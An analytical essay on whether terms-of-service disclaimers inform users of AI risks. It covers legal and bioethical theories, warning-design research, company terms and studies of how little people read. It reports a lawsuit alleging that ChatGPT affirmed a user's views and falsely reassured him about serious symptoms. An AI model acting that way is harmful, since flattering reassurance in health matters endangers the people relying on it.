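# Can buried terms of service count as informing users about AI risks?

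## What it takes to inform someone of a risk

Terms of service, also called terms of use, are the standard contract a person accepts to use a product. People usually accept them by ticking a box or signing up, and can use the product for years without opening the document. AI companies put much of their risk information there, including statements that a chatbot's answers may be false and should not replace professional advice. Buried disclosure is risk information that appears only in a document the user can ignore. Whether it informs anyone depends on what informing means, and contract lawyers, philosophers of medicine and psychologists who study warning labels have given different answers.

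In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice from its chatbot, ChatGPT, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). His lawyers give his side in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible, and over the following months he started asking about his health. In June 2025 he had a series of dizzy spells. ChatGPT's answers attributed them to a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. In July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was very likely minor and "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors concluded that lack of movement had caused the clots.

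Winters had received some warnings. In October 2024, ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider in an answer about numbness in his thigh. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer, and then stopped. A small label on the screen read: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's terms contained a fuller warning not to rely on output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. If Winters, like most users, accepted those terms without opening them, had OpenAI informed him of the risk he was taking?

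The company does treat the terms as a partial answer. After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson directed the reporter to the same clause and said the company also trains its products to prompt people to seek professional advice.

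In one sense OpenAI had informed Winters, because he could have clicked on a link and read the text. A court might also find that he had constructive notice, which means the law treats a person as having known something they had a fair chance to learn. Courts attach conditions to that finding, but they do not require actual knowledge. In the everyday sense, however, a person who never saw a sentence has not been informed by it. Being informed in that sense requires uptake, meaning that the person noticed, understood and retained what the company disclosed.

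A person can be informed in one of these senses but not another. Someone who has never opened a contract may know from the newspapers that chatbots invent facts, and someone who scrolled to the bottom of the terms may have taken in none of it. It is also easy to show that someone was informed in one sense and claim that they were informed in another. OpenAI introduces its clause with the words "When you use our Services you understand and agree", which stipulates that users understand without establishing that they do.

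### A fair chance to read

Under contract law's long-standing duty to read, people who sign or click accept all the terms, including those they never looked at. In *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, Barnes defends the rule, pointing out that courts have kept it despite over a century of scholarly objections to its use for standard forms. The philosophical position behind the rule is the fair-opportunity view, which holds that a company has done enough once it gives people a reasonable chance to read.

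The best-known argument that people can agree to terms they have not read comes from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he conceded that nobody agrees to boilerplate line by line. Customers agree specifically to the few things the parties discuss, such as the price, and to the general type of transaction. Llewellyn argued that they give "blanket assent" to the rest of the seller's form, so long as its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the bargain the customers thought they were making. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), Randy Barnett compared clicking "I agree" with promising a friend to do whatever the friend has written in a sealed envelope. The promise is real, even if unwise, and the person making it knows that they have not seen the contents. Barnett also excluded terms so unusual that no reasonable person would expect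 them.

A second, practical argument is that forcing everyone to read and understand every contract would bring ordinary commerce to a halt. Hillman and Rachlinski, in the *New York University Law Review*, accepted that the internet may give companies more opportunity to exploit consumers, but still concluded that blanket assent would be enough for online contracts. They paired it with two traditional safeguards, which let courts refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair or that defeat the customer's reasonable expectations. A third argument is that adults have a responsibility to know that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser", as the lawyer Brenda Leong put it in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

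Critics reply that the assent is a fiction. Public Citizen's *ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts* uses that word, arguing that clicking is neither meaningful nor informed. The objection is stronger if it is most likely irrational for consumers to bother reading, as *Defending Form Contract Consent* grants even though it upholds the rule. If sensible people would not read the terms, having the chance to do so is a weak reason to treat them as though they had. Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, reject the duty to read as unworkable. They would enforce buried terms that are at least as favourable as the typical consumer expects, and require a standard warning box for unfavourable terms that consumers do not expect.

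A more serious problem with applying the fair-opportunity view to AI risks is that Llewellyn and Barnett were explaining when a term binds someone, not when it informs them. An arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, has its full effect even on people who have never heard of it, but a warning can protect only people who know about it. OpenAI's clause about professional advice both shifts responsibility to the user and warns about the product. An argument for holding users to the clause does not show that it has warned them.

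### Informing as something that has to succeed

Many philosophers of medicine hold the uptake view, that to inform people is to bring them to understand. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill objected to picturing information as a substance that passes from one party to another. They argued that informing is something one person does with another, and that it fails if the words are unintelligible or irrelevant to the person they are meant for. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp reached a similar conclusion from the idea of autonomy in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A patient who does not substantially understand a proposal cannot autonomously authorise it, so a disclosure should be judged by whether people end up understanding what they need for the decision. Disclosure may even be unnecessary if the patient already knows this.

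*Informed Consent*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, explains that doctors have to disclose only the material risks of an operation, meaning those that a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. The entry calls it a misreading to think that they must explain every risk, which nobody could do.

Medicine regularly misses even that standard. In a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, cited in Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021), 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Dougherty observes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) that malpractice would be widespread if valid consent required understanding. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan suggested in 2003 that participants in a trial with a favourable balance of risk and benefit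 may not need to understand everything the researchers disclose, though he allowed that consent "cannot be entirely ignorant".

Millum and Bromwich develop this into a theory using a pair of cases. In both, a researcher tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and adds that there may be unknown ones. In the first case, she has told him all she knows. In the second, she is withholding a third risk. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. They conclude that the purpose of disclosure is to keep the researcher from controlling the decision by controlling the information, rather than to produce understanding as such. On their account, she must disclose what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear. The volunteer need only understand that she is asking for his consent, how to give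 or refuse it, and what he would be consenting to.

This looks like good news for buried disclosure, but I doubt that it is.

The same paper requires disclosure in a form that people can understand. It counts explaining risks in English to someone known to speak only Spanish as another way of controlling that person's decision. It adds that researchers risk invalidating consent when they keep using methods they know to fail while better ones are available. This argument is about consent forms, but it seems to apply also to a company that knows its users don't open the terms and could show them the risks on screen instead.

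### Which risks, and who runs them

Consent is only part of the matter. A patient consents to something that somebody else will do, and the closest parallel in a chatbot is the use of conversations as data. Winters's lawyers describe a memory feature, on by default, that stored notes about his illnesses and his faith. It makes sense to ask whether he had validly given permission for that.

A user puts himself in danger when he believes a false answer. OpenAI explains in its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes in *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, that false answers occur because ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, and those are not always the most accurate. The most harmful false answers are bad health and legal advice. Valid permission doesn't protect a man who stays in his recliner because he believes the answer. He needs to know, at that moment, that it could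 be wrong.

A warning about emotional dependence is harder to place. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT's constant affirmation drew Winters away from his family, including his wife, a registered nurse. This kind of dependence builds up over months, so there may be no single ChatGPT answer where a warning would belong.

### The steps from a warning to an action

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the Communication-Human Information Processing model of how warnings succeed or fail. In this model, a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, find it credible and feel moved to comply before any behaviour changes. The process can stop at any of these stages, according to *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness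 in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001).

For terms of service the model needs two changes. Users must open the document before they can notice anything in it, and they must remember the warning later, because they accept the terms long before they meet the risk. Belief and motivation can go into the last step, acting. The probability that a buried warning changes what a user does is then a product:

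P(warning works) = P(open) × P(read | open) × P(understand | read) × P(recall when needed | understand) × P(act | recall)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier steps. In an invented example, if 5% of users open the terms, half of those read the warning, 60% of the readers understand it, 30% of those recall it at the right moment and half of those act on it, the warning works for about 2 users in 1,000. Rewriting the clause so that every reader understands it raises the figure to just under 4 in 1,000. Better wording cannot raise it above 5%, because only 5% of users open the terms.

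A comprehension rate measured in a laboratory may not be accurate in this formula, because laboratory participants read at the experimenter's request, while the people who choose to open a contract are unusual. Getting everyone to open the terms would also change the later factors, since people who see a text only because they must will probably read less of it. The formula also covers only one route, and people can get the same warning from a friend or a news story.

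Uptake is complete at the fourth step, so someone who recalls a warning and disregards it, perhaps for good reasons, is still informed. The last step can fail by itself. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swiss patient in his sixties who had double vision after a heart procedure. His doctor had told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT instead, hoping for a less alarming explanation than a stroke. The answer included advice to inform his physician, along with the reassurance that such disturbances usually pass. He stayed at home for about another 24 hours, until a third episode, and the hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply.

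Wogalter and colleagues conclude from the research that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. When a warning appears beside the answer, users don't have to open anything and hardly have to remember it. Wogalter and colleagues also recommend that a warning state the hazard, its specific consequences and how to avoid it. The label on Winters's screen stated a hazard and an instruction, both vaguely, and left out the consequences.

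### Trust, reliance and the single answer

Acting on a warning about a chatbot mostly means checking an answer or setting it aside. The standard vocabulary for describing these responses comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, above all from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the person's behaviour in accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since people who trust a system and intend to use it may not have enough time to engage it.

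Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Too much trust encourages overreliance, which means accepting wrong output. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew left a faulty navigation system uncorrected for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust encourages underreliance, which means rejecting correct output, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers. A good warning should therefore help people match their trust to the system's reliability, not just lower it.

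A warning should also help people tell when a system is more or less reliable. Lee and See call trust specific when it changes with the system's capability across functions and over time. A warning at sign-up can hardly produce such trust. Winters first asked about geography and scripture, and he got the answer about his groin thirteen months later, after OpenAI had updated the product several times.

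Users also can't be relied on to judge the risk of each answer themselves. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians and patients rated 100 of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. Sixteen answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of three physicians, though only one was flagged by two. The physicians rated the flagged answers less useful and less correct than the rest, but the patients found them just as useful and empathetic. A patient who knew only that about one answer in six might be harmful would have had to check all 100 to find the 16.

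## What AI companies say in their terms and on the screen

An AI company can disclose a risk in its terms of service, in an on-screen notice, in the AI's answer or in a technical document. On-screen notices are fixed text in the product's interface, like the label in Winters's chats. Technical documents include system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their testing, and transparency notes, which explain how a product works and where it fails.

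### What the terms contain

The warning about professional advice is one of several conditions in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026. Users must also check answers for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate", before using or sharing them. They must not use output about a person in ways that might have a "legal or material impact" on that person, and the examples include medical decisions. Taken literally, this would forbid someone in Winters's position from using an answer about his own body to decide whether to see a doctor. The other examples, such as credit and employment, suggest that the drafters had lenders and employers in mind.

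Bloomberg Government reported a stricter rule, under which users may not seek tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI said it had not changed how its models behave, and Karan Singhal, the head of its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. The rule therefore restricts users, but the product still answers their health questions, so they could not guess the rule from using it.

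Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its chatbot Claude, took effect on 8 October 2025. *Acknowledgment of AI Output Inaccuracy Risk* (2026), from the company policy archive ConductAtlas, gives the same date for the version archived on 21 October 2026. Anthropic tells users not to rely on any output without independently confirming it. It adds that answers may be wrong even if they look accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity". This warning is useful because people might otherwise take an exact dosage or a full legal citation as a sign of careful research. Anthropic singles out financial advice, saying that users may not rely on Claude to buy or sell securities. Its clause on relying on answers has no separate line about doctors or lawyers.

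In the terms for its Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2025) warns of answers that "seem convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate". According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks users not to treat output as their only source of truth or as professional advice. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) notes that Google also acknowledges inaccuracy in its terms and makes users responsible for checking.

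The clauses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are general warnings that any answer may be wrong. They don't identify which answers are wrong, give error rates, or separate the subjects the product handles well from those it handles badly. Even a careful reader would learn roughly what they could have learned from the label under the chat box, plus the fact that errors can be convincing.

The terms are more concrete about data and money. OpenAI and Anthropic may use conversations to train their models unless the user opts out. Even after users opt out, Anthropic trains on conversations that they rate with a thumbs up or down and on those it flags for safety review. Microsoft may use conversations to operate and improve Copilot, and warns people not to share anything they would not want it to review. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months,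 whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is the same except that it counts six months of payments. Microsoft's general Services Agreement, which also applies to Copilot, limits liability to a month's fee, or $10 if the service is free, according to the version of 30 September 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*.

Anthropic prints its liability section largely in capitals, it says, "to make sure that you see it". Its warning that answers may be wrong is in ordinary type several sections earlier. OpenAI puts its warning about relying on output in capitals, but within its disclaimer of warranties. In both documents, the use of capitals corresponds more closely to the company's legal exposure than to the danger to the user.

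Emotional dependence, the third harm that Winters's lawyers allege, appears in neither OpenAI's terms nor Microsoft's. Microsoft's terms for Copilot open by welcoming the user to "your personal AI companion".

### What appears on the screen

The label in Winters's chats was seven words long. In its 18 August transparency note for individual Copilot users, Microsoft (2026) writes that its interface also reminds people that Copilot can make mistakes.

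The transparency note is far more specific. Microsoft warns in it that Copilot may invent plausible content and may misrepresent even a good source. Copilot works best in English. When people type questions, it tries to base its answers on web pages, which lowers the risk of unsupported claims, and it lists links so that they can check. Agents, which carry out tasks for the user, can follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they handle. Microsoft also writes that AI can seem empathetic but does not replace professional help, and it urges anyone with depression or suicidal thoughts to seek that help.

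This kind of information could help people decide when to trust Copilot and when to check it. But Microsoft publishes it on a support page, and someone can use Copilot every day without learning that the page exists. By the definition in the previous section, a transparency note is buried disclosure, as the terms are. The notice shown closest to the answer gives the least specific information.

Companies can put a term in front of users when they choose to. In August 2025 Anthropic asked existing users to decide whether it could train on their conversations and, if they agreed, keep the data for five years. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) describes a pop-up window that presented the choice inside the app. After 8 October, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic had a reason to interrupt them because it needed their answer. Warning users that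 Claude may be wrong requires no answer, and the terms simply record that they "acknowledge and agree".

Disclosure within answers is harder to characterize because the model writes it anew each time. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found explicit medical disclaimers in under 1% of the newest models' answers to health questions. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) used a broader definition and found a disclaimer or a referral to professional care in 99% of answers.

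The table compares these places. A dash means none of the notices or studies described so far covers the risk.

| Risk | Terms | On-screen notice | In-answer disclosure | Technical documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output | OpenAI (Jan 2026): "may not always be accurate". Anthropic (Oct 2025): errors can look accurate. Microsoft (Oct 2025): "can make mistakes" | ChatGPT (label in Winters's case): "can make mistakes". Copilot: a similar reminder | Copilot: links to web sources with some answers | Microsoft (Aug 2026): may invent content or misrepresent good sources |
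| Professional advice | OpenAI: output is no substitute. Anthropic: no reliance for investment. Microsoft: not for "important advice" | ChatGPT: "Check important info", with no mention of doctors or lawyers | Under 1% or 99% of answers, depending on the definition and the study | Microsoft: AI does not replace professional help |
| Emotional dependence | Absent from OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms | — | — | Microsoft: AI can seem empathetic |
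| Data use | OpenAI and Anthropic: training unless the user opts out. Microsoft: use to improve Copilot | Anthropic (2025): pop-up with a compulsory choice | — | Microsoft: personalisation from chat history, with an opt-out |
| Limits on liability | OpenAI and Anthropic: $100 or recent payments. Microsoft, in ConductAtlas (Sept 2026): a month's fee, or $10 if free | — | — | Not among the limitations that Microsoft lists |

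### "For entertainment purposes only"

"Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" was the most widely noticed sentence in any of these documents. It appeared in the Copilot terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, where Microsoft listed ten points under the heading "Important disclosures & warnings". The first point covered the possibility of advertising, and the seventh began with the entertainment sentence. In that seventh point, Microsoft also told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk.

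The sentence drew little public attention for more than five months. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* recounts how it then spread across social media over a weekend in early April 2026. Some people took it as a sign that Microsoft lacked confidence in its product. Others compared it to the disclaimers of psychics and ghost hunters. Legal analysts cited by The Next Web attributed the wording to a lawyer who tried to limit the company's liability and went too far.

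The clause covered the consumer version of Copilot: the computer and phone apps, the Copilot websites, and conversations with Copilot inside other apps. It did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, except where a particular service adopted the terms. The Next Web's headline is misleading because the $30 a month it mentions is the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Some of the marketing that the article contrasts with the clause, such as the pitch to workers in Word and Excel, also promoted Microsoft 365 products.

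Even so, the clause was at odds with the consumer product. In the same terms, Microsoft explains how to shop through Copilot and have it carry out tasks. It also tells people to check Copilot's information "before you make decisions or act", which assumes that they will use it for decisions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was meanwhile describing Copilot as "becoming a true daily habit". Several products were also called Copilot, so many users could hardly have known whether the clause applied to the one they were using.

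A Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion in Bing, that it no longer reflected how people use the product, and that Microsoft would change it in the next update. This explains where the phrase came from but not why Microsoft kept it. According to ITPro, versions of the terms going back to 2023 described the services as "for entertainment purposes", without the word "only". In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had rewritten the terms to make them "clearer and simpler", and the new sentence was blunter than the old one.

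The episode also shows that terms can mislead people who do read them. By Microsoft's own later account, someone who read this clause in March 2026 and believed it would have had a false idea of what Copilot was for. The advice beside it, not to rely on Copilot for anything important, was sensible, and the spokesperson did not withdraw it. But a reader had no way to tell that the clause was outdated while the advice still applied.

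A new version of Microsoft's general Services Agreement took effect on 30 September 2026. In its summary of the changes, Microsoft (2026) mentions a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer statement of which versions the agreement covers, but does not mention entertainment. This does not show whether Microsoft has kept its promise, because the entertainment clause was in the separate Copilot terms, to which the agreement refers.

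The September version of the agreement, which ConductAtlas captured, also forbids using the AI services "without appropriate human oversight" for decisions that may seriously affect anyone's finances, legal position or life opportunities. TechRadar's *Microsoft alters terms of service* reported that Microsoft had already added a line in 2024 saying its AI services are not substitutes for professional advice. For a time, Copilot users had therefore agreed both that the product was for entertainment and that a human should oversee the serious decisions they made with it.

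### Medical disclaimers inside answers

Sharma and colleagues measured how often models' answers to medical questions carry a disclaimer. They collected 500 health questions that people commonly search for online, 100 in each of five groups: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, each with a plain question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Between February and April 2025, they put the questions to 17 text models and the images to 14 models that can read images, three times each. The years in their results are therefore the years the models were released, not the years the answers were collected.

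Under their narrow definition, an answer had a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count, so the reminder that Winters received about his numb thigh would not have qualified.

By this measure, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the health questions from the 2022 generation, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. The decline is clear, but the yearly figures come from few models. The 2022 generation has only one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 generation has four, two of which gave no disclaimers. One model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the 2024 figure by giving disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If that figure is a simple average of the year's nine models, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, already close to the 2025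 level.

Disclaimers were also never spread evenly across health topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where following a wrong answer can poison someone.

The results for images are less certain. Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, are 26.9% for mammograms, 68.8% for chest X-rays and 26.0% for skin. Averaging the four 2025 models across the three kinds of image gives about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published figure, so the published 2025 figure is probably a mistake. The rate for OpenAI's models fell steeply on any calculation. For mammograms, GPT-4o's rate went from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version.

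Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through the programming interface for software developers, and they acknowledge that answers in the consumer apps may differ. App users may also see a label on the screen.

Studies published in 2026 give much higher figures. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports 99%, but that figure includes referrals, which Sharma and colleagues left out. It also found that recent models refer people more explicitly and urgently when the case is urgent. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on low back pain and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions, but in only 28% of answers when the question came with an image. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave no disclaimers with the images.

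Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, used a definition close to that of Sharma and colleagues, counting only explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. It found such statements in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. The wording of the question, the version of the model and the kind of patient may all affect how often disclaimers appear. Users therefore cannot count on seeing a disclaimer, and they can infer little about an answer's safety from the lack of one.

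Sharma and colleagues could not trace the decline in explicit disclaimers to particular design changes, because companies do not publish how these messages are produced. They suggest that text models may prioritize fluent conversation and engagement. They also found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This would be consistent with companies deciding that better models need less hedging, but newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, so the correlation could just reflect changes in both over time.

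Another possibility is that referrals have partly replaced disclaimers. OpenAI told Live Science that it trains its products to suggest professional advice, which a model can do without mentioning that it is not a doctor. A referral gives users a next step, but "see a doctor if it continues" does not tell them that the rest of the answer may be wrong. The answer that reassured the Swiss patient with double vision also advised him to inform his physician.

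Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The image models already did this a little, adding more disclaimers for suspicious mammograms and cancerous skin than for harmless findings. But the seriousness of a case is separate from the quality of the answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies to test whether disclaimers were more common where more of the answers were potentially harmful. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between the two, so its disclaimers gave a patient almost no help in telling which emergencies it handled dangerously.

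## Whether people open, read and understand terms

Surveys are a poor guide to how many people read the contracts they accept. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites surveys in which between 1% and 65% of internet users said they read terms or privacy policies. Studies that recorded whether people opened the text and how long they stayed on it provide better evidence. Most of these studies looked at software licences and privacy policies, which people accept in much the same way as a chatbot's terms.

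### Opening the document

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used the browsing records of American households that had let a research company log every web page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the websites of 66 software companies, most of which sold their programs and ten of which gave them away. All the companies posted the licence, the contract that governs use of the program, but none required customers to accept it at checkout, so anyone who opened it had chosen to.

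Bakos and colleagues counted any stay of one second or more on the licence page as an opening. Even so, people opened the licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits (0.05%) to the companies that sold software. Some of those visitors had probably come for another reason, such as finding a manual, so the researchers also looked at people who began to pay. Over the whole month, 6 of 3,534 such buyers (0.17%) opened the licence, the highest rate for paid software on any of the study's definitions. The version that Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen published in 2014 covers 90 companies and has the same overall result, with one or two shoppers in 1,000 opening the licence.

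People opened licences more often when they had some reason for suspicion. The rate was higher for small companies than for large ones. For free programs, it was 0.14% of visits, about three times the rate for paid ones. Bakos and colleagues suggest that shoppers may rely on a large company's reputation instead of reading its contract. If chatbot users do the same, they will read the terms of the best-known products least often.

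A link at the foot of a page is easy to miss, which might explain why so few people clicked. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011) tested this explanation on the same browsing records, adding 25 sellers that made buyers click "I agree". At 22 of them, the licence was behind a link near the button. Of these sellers' 205 buyers, 3 clicked the link (1.46%). At sellers that only posted the licence somewhere on the site, 4 of 2,786 buyers opened it (0.14%).

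Marotta-Wurgler averaged six comparisons of this kind and estimated that an "I agree" button adds 0.36 percentage points to readership, or one more reader for every 278 shoppers. Even this small effect is doubtful, because when she accounted for differences between companies, products and shoppers, it became slightly negative for shoppers in general and statistically indistinguishable from zero for buyers. She had found earlier that removing one of the clicks needed to reach a licence raised readership by only 0.05 percentage points.

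Someone signing up for a chatbot is in roughly the same position as those 205 buyers, so 1.46% is probably a better comparison than one or two in 1,000. But that figure is based on only three people, and Marotta-Wurgler gives a margin of error from 0% to 3%. Her counts also differ slightly from the earlier paper's, with 40 openings in the same 120,545 visits instead of 55. On either count, people opened the licence in fewer than one visit in 2,000.

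### How much people read

Shoppers who opened a licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it. The average licence was 2,277 words long and would have taken 8 to 10 minutes to read. Three of the sellers in Marotta-Wurgler's study displayed the whole text in a scrolling box on the payment page instead of only linking to it. Visitors stayed on that page for a median of 65 seconds, during which they also had to enter personal details such as their name and address.

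In an experiment reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop, with two clauses planted in its terms. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

The students could skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. They could not skip the terms, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

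A few patient readers pull up the average reading times. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, put the students' median time on the terms at 14 seconds, long enough to read about 60 words. They also repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. In a 2019 survey that they cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, but 77.6% of the participants skipped NameDrop's, and 83.4% accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ".

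Those acceptance rates are weaker evidence than the reading times. In the second experiment, participants went to the next page whether or not they agreed, and someone who noticed the kidney clause could have taken it for a joke. Refusals are hard to interpret too. Only 2% of the students noticed the planted clauses but 7% refused the terms, so most of those who refused must have had another reason.

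In *I agree to the terms and conditions*, Steinfeld (2016) used eye tracking to compare people who saw a privacy policy automatically with people who saw only a tick-box and a link to it. Almost 80% of the 64 people in the second group ticked the box without opening the link, according to Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's summary. The people who saw the policy automatically spent close to a minute on it, enough time to read about half of its 451 words at a normal speed.

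| Study | Who was reading | Time needed | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakos and colleagues | Shoppers who chose to open a software licence | 8–10 minutes | 29 seconds (median) |
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) | Students who had to pass through NameDrop's terms | 15–17 minutes | 51 seconds (mean), 14 seconds (median) |
| Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) | Adults aged 50 and over who read NameDrop's terms | 16–27 minutes | 81 seconds (mean) |
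| Steinfeld | People who saw a short policy automatically | Just under 2 minutes | About 1 minute |

The studies differ too much for exact comparison, but the time people spend reading seems to depend little on the length of the text. In about a minute, someone can read all of a 250-word notice or about a twentieth of NameDrop's terms. A reader who starts at the top and stops after a minute will not reach a warning in the middle of those terms, however clearly the company has worded it.

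### Whether higher stakes would make people read

The NameDrop experiments may make people look more careless than they are. Participants knew they were taking part in a study and didn't expect to lose a child or a kidney, whereas real customers have money or personal data to lose. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also told the older group that they were evaluating a site before its launch.

The evidence suggests that experiments overstate how often people open terms. About a quarter of the participants in the NameDrop experiments opened the privacy policy, and about a fifth of Steinfeld's participants opened the link. Among real buyers spending their own money, the rate was at most 1.46%. People who have set aside time for a study, and who may suspect that someone is watching, probably pay more attention than they would at home. But in a 2011 experiment by Groom and Calo, cited by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch,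 none of 120 people using a fake search engine clicked on its privacy policy.

The software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward, which might include cash, to users who read that section and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize. The episode shows how seldom customers read that far unprompted, though not how they would have responded if the prize had been advertised.

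People probably read somewhat longer when more is at stake. In Marotta-Wurgler's records, buyers who opened a licence that was posted on the site spent a median of 76.5 seconds on it, compared with about 30 seconds for all visitors who opened one. But only four buyers did so, and the typical program in the original study cost $64, so a buyer had far less to lose than someone asking a chatbot about chest pain.

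But that person accepted the terms earlier, perhaps when they wanted help with a letter. Winters, who first asked ChatGPT about geography and the Bible, had little reason to look for a warning about medical advice when signing up.

### What reading would cost

The best-known estimate of the time that reading would take comes from McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, who argue that this time is itself a form of payment for using a website. They took the privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. With the averages that ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports, the calculation is:

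2,500 words ÷ 250 words per minute = 10 minutes per policy

1,462 websites a year × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours

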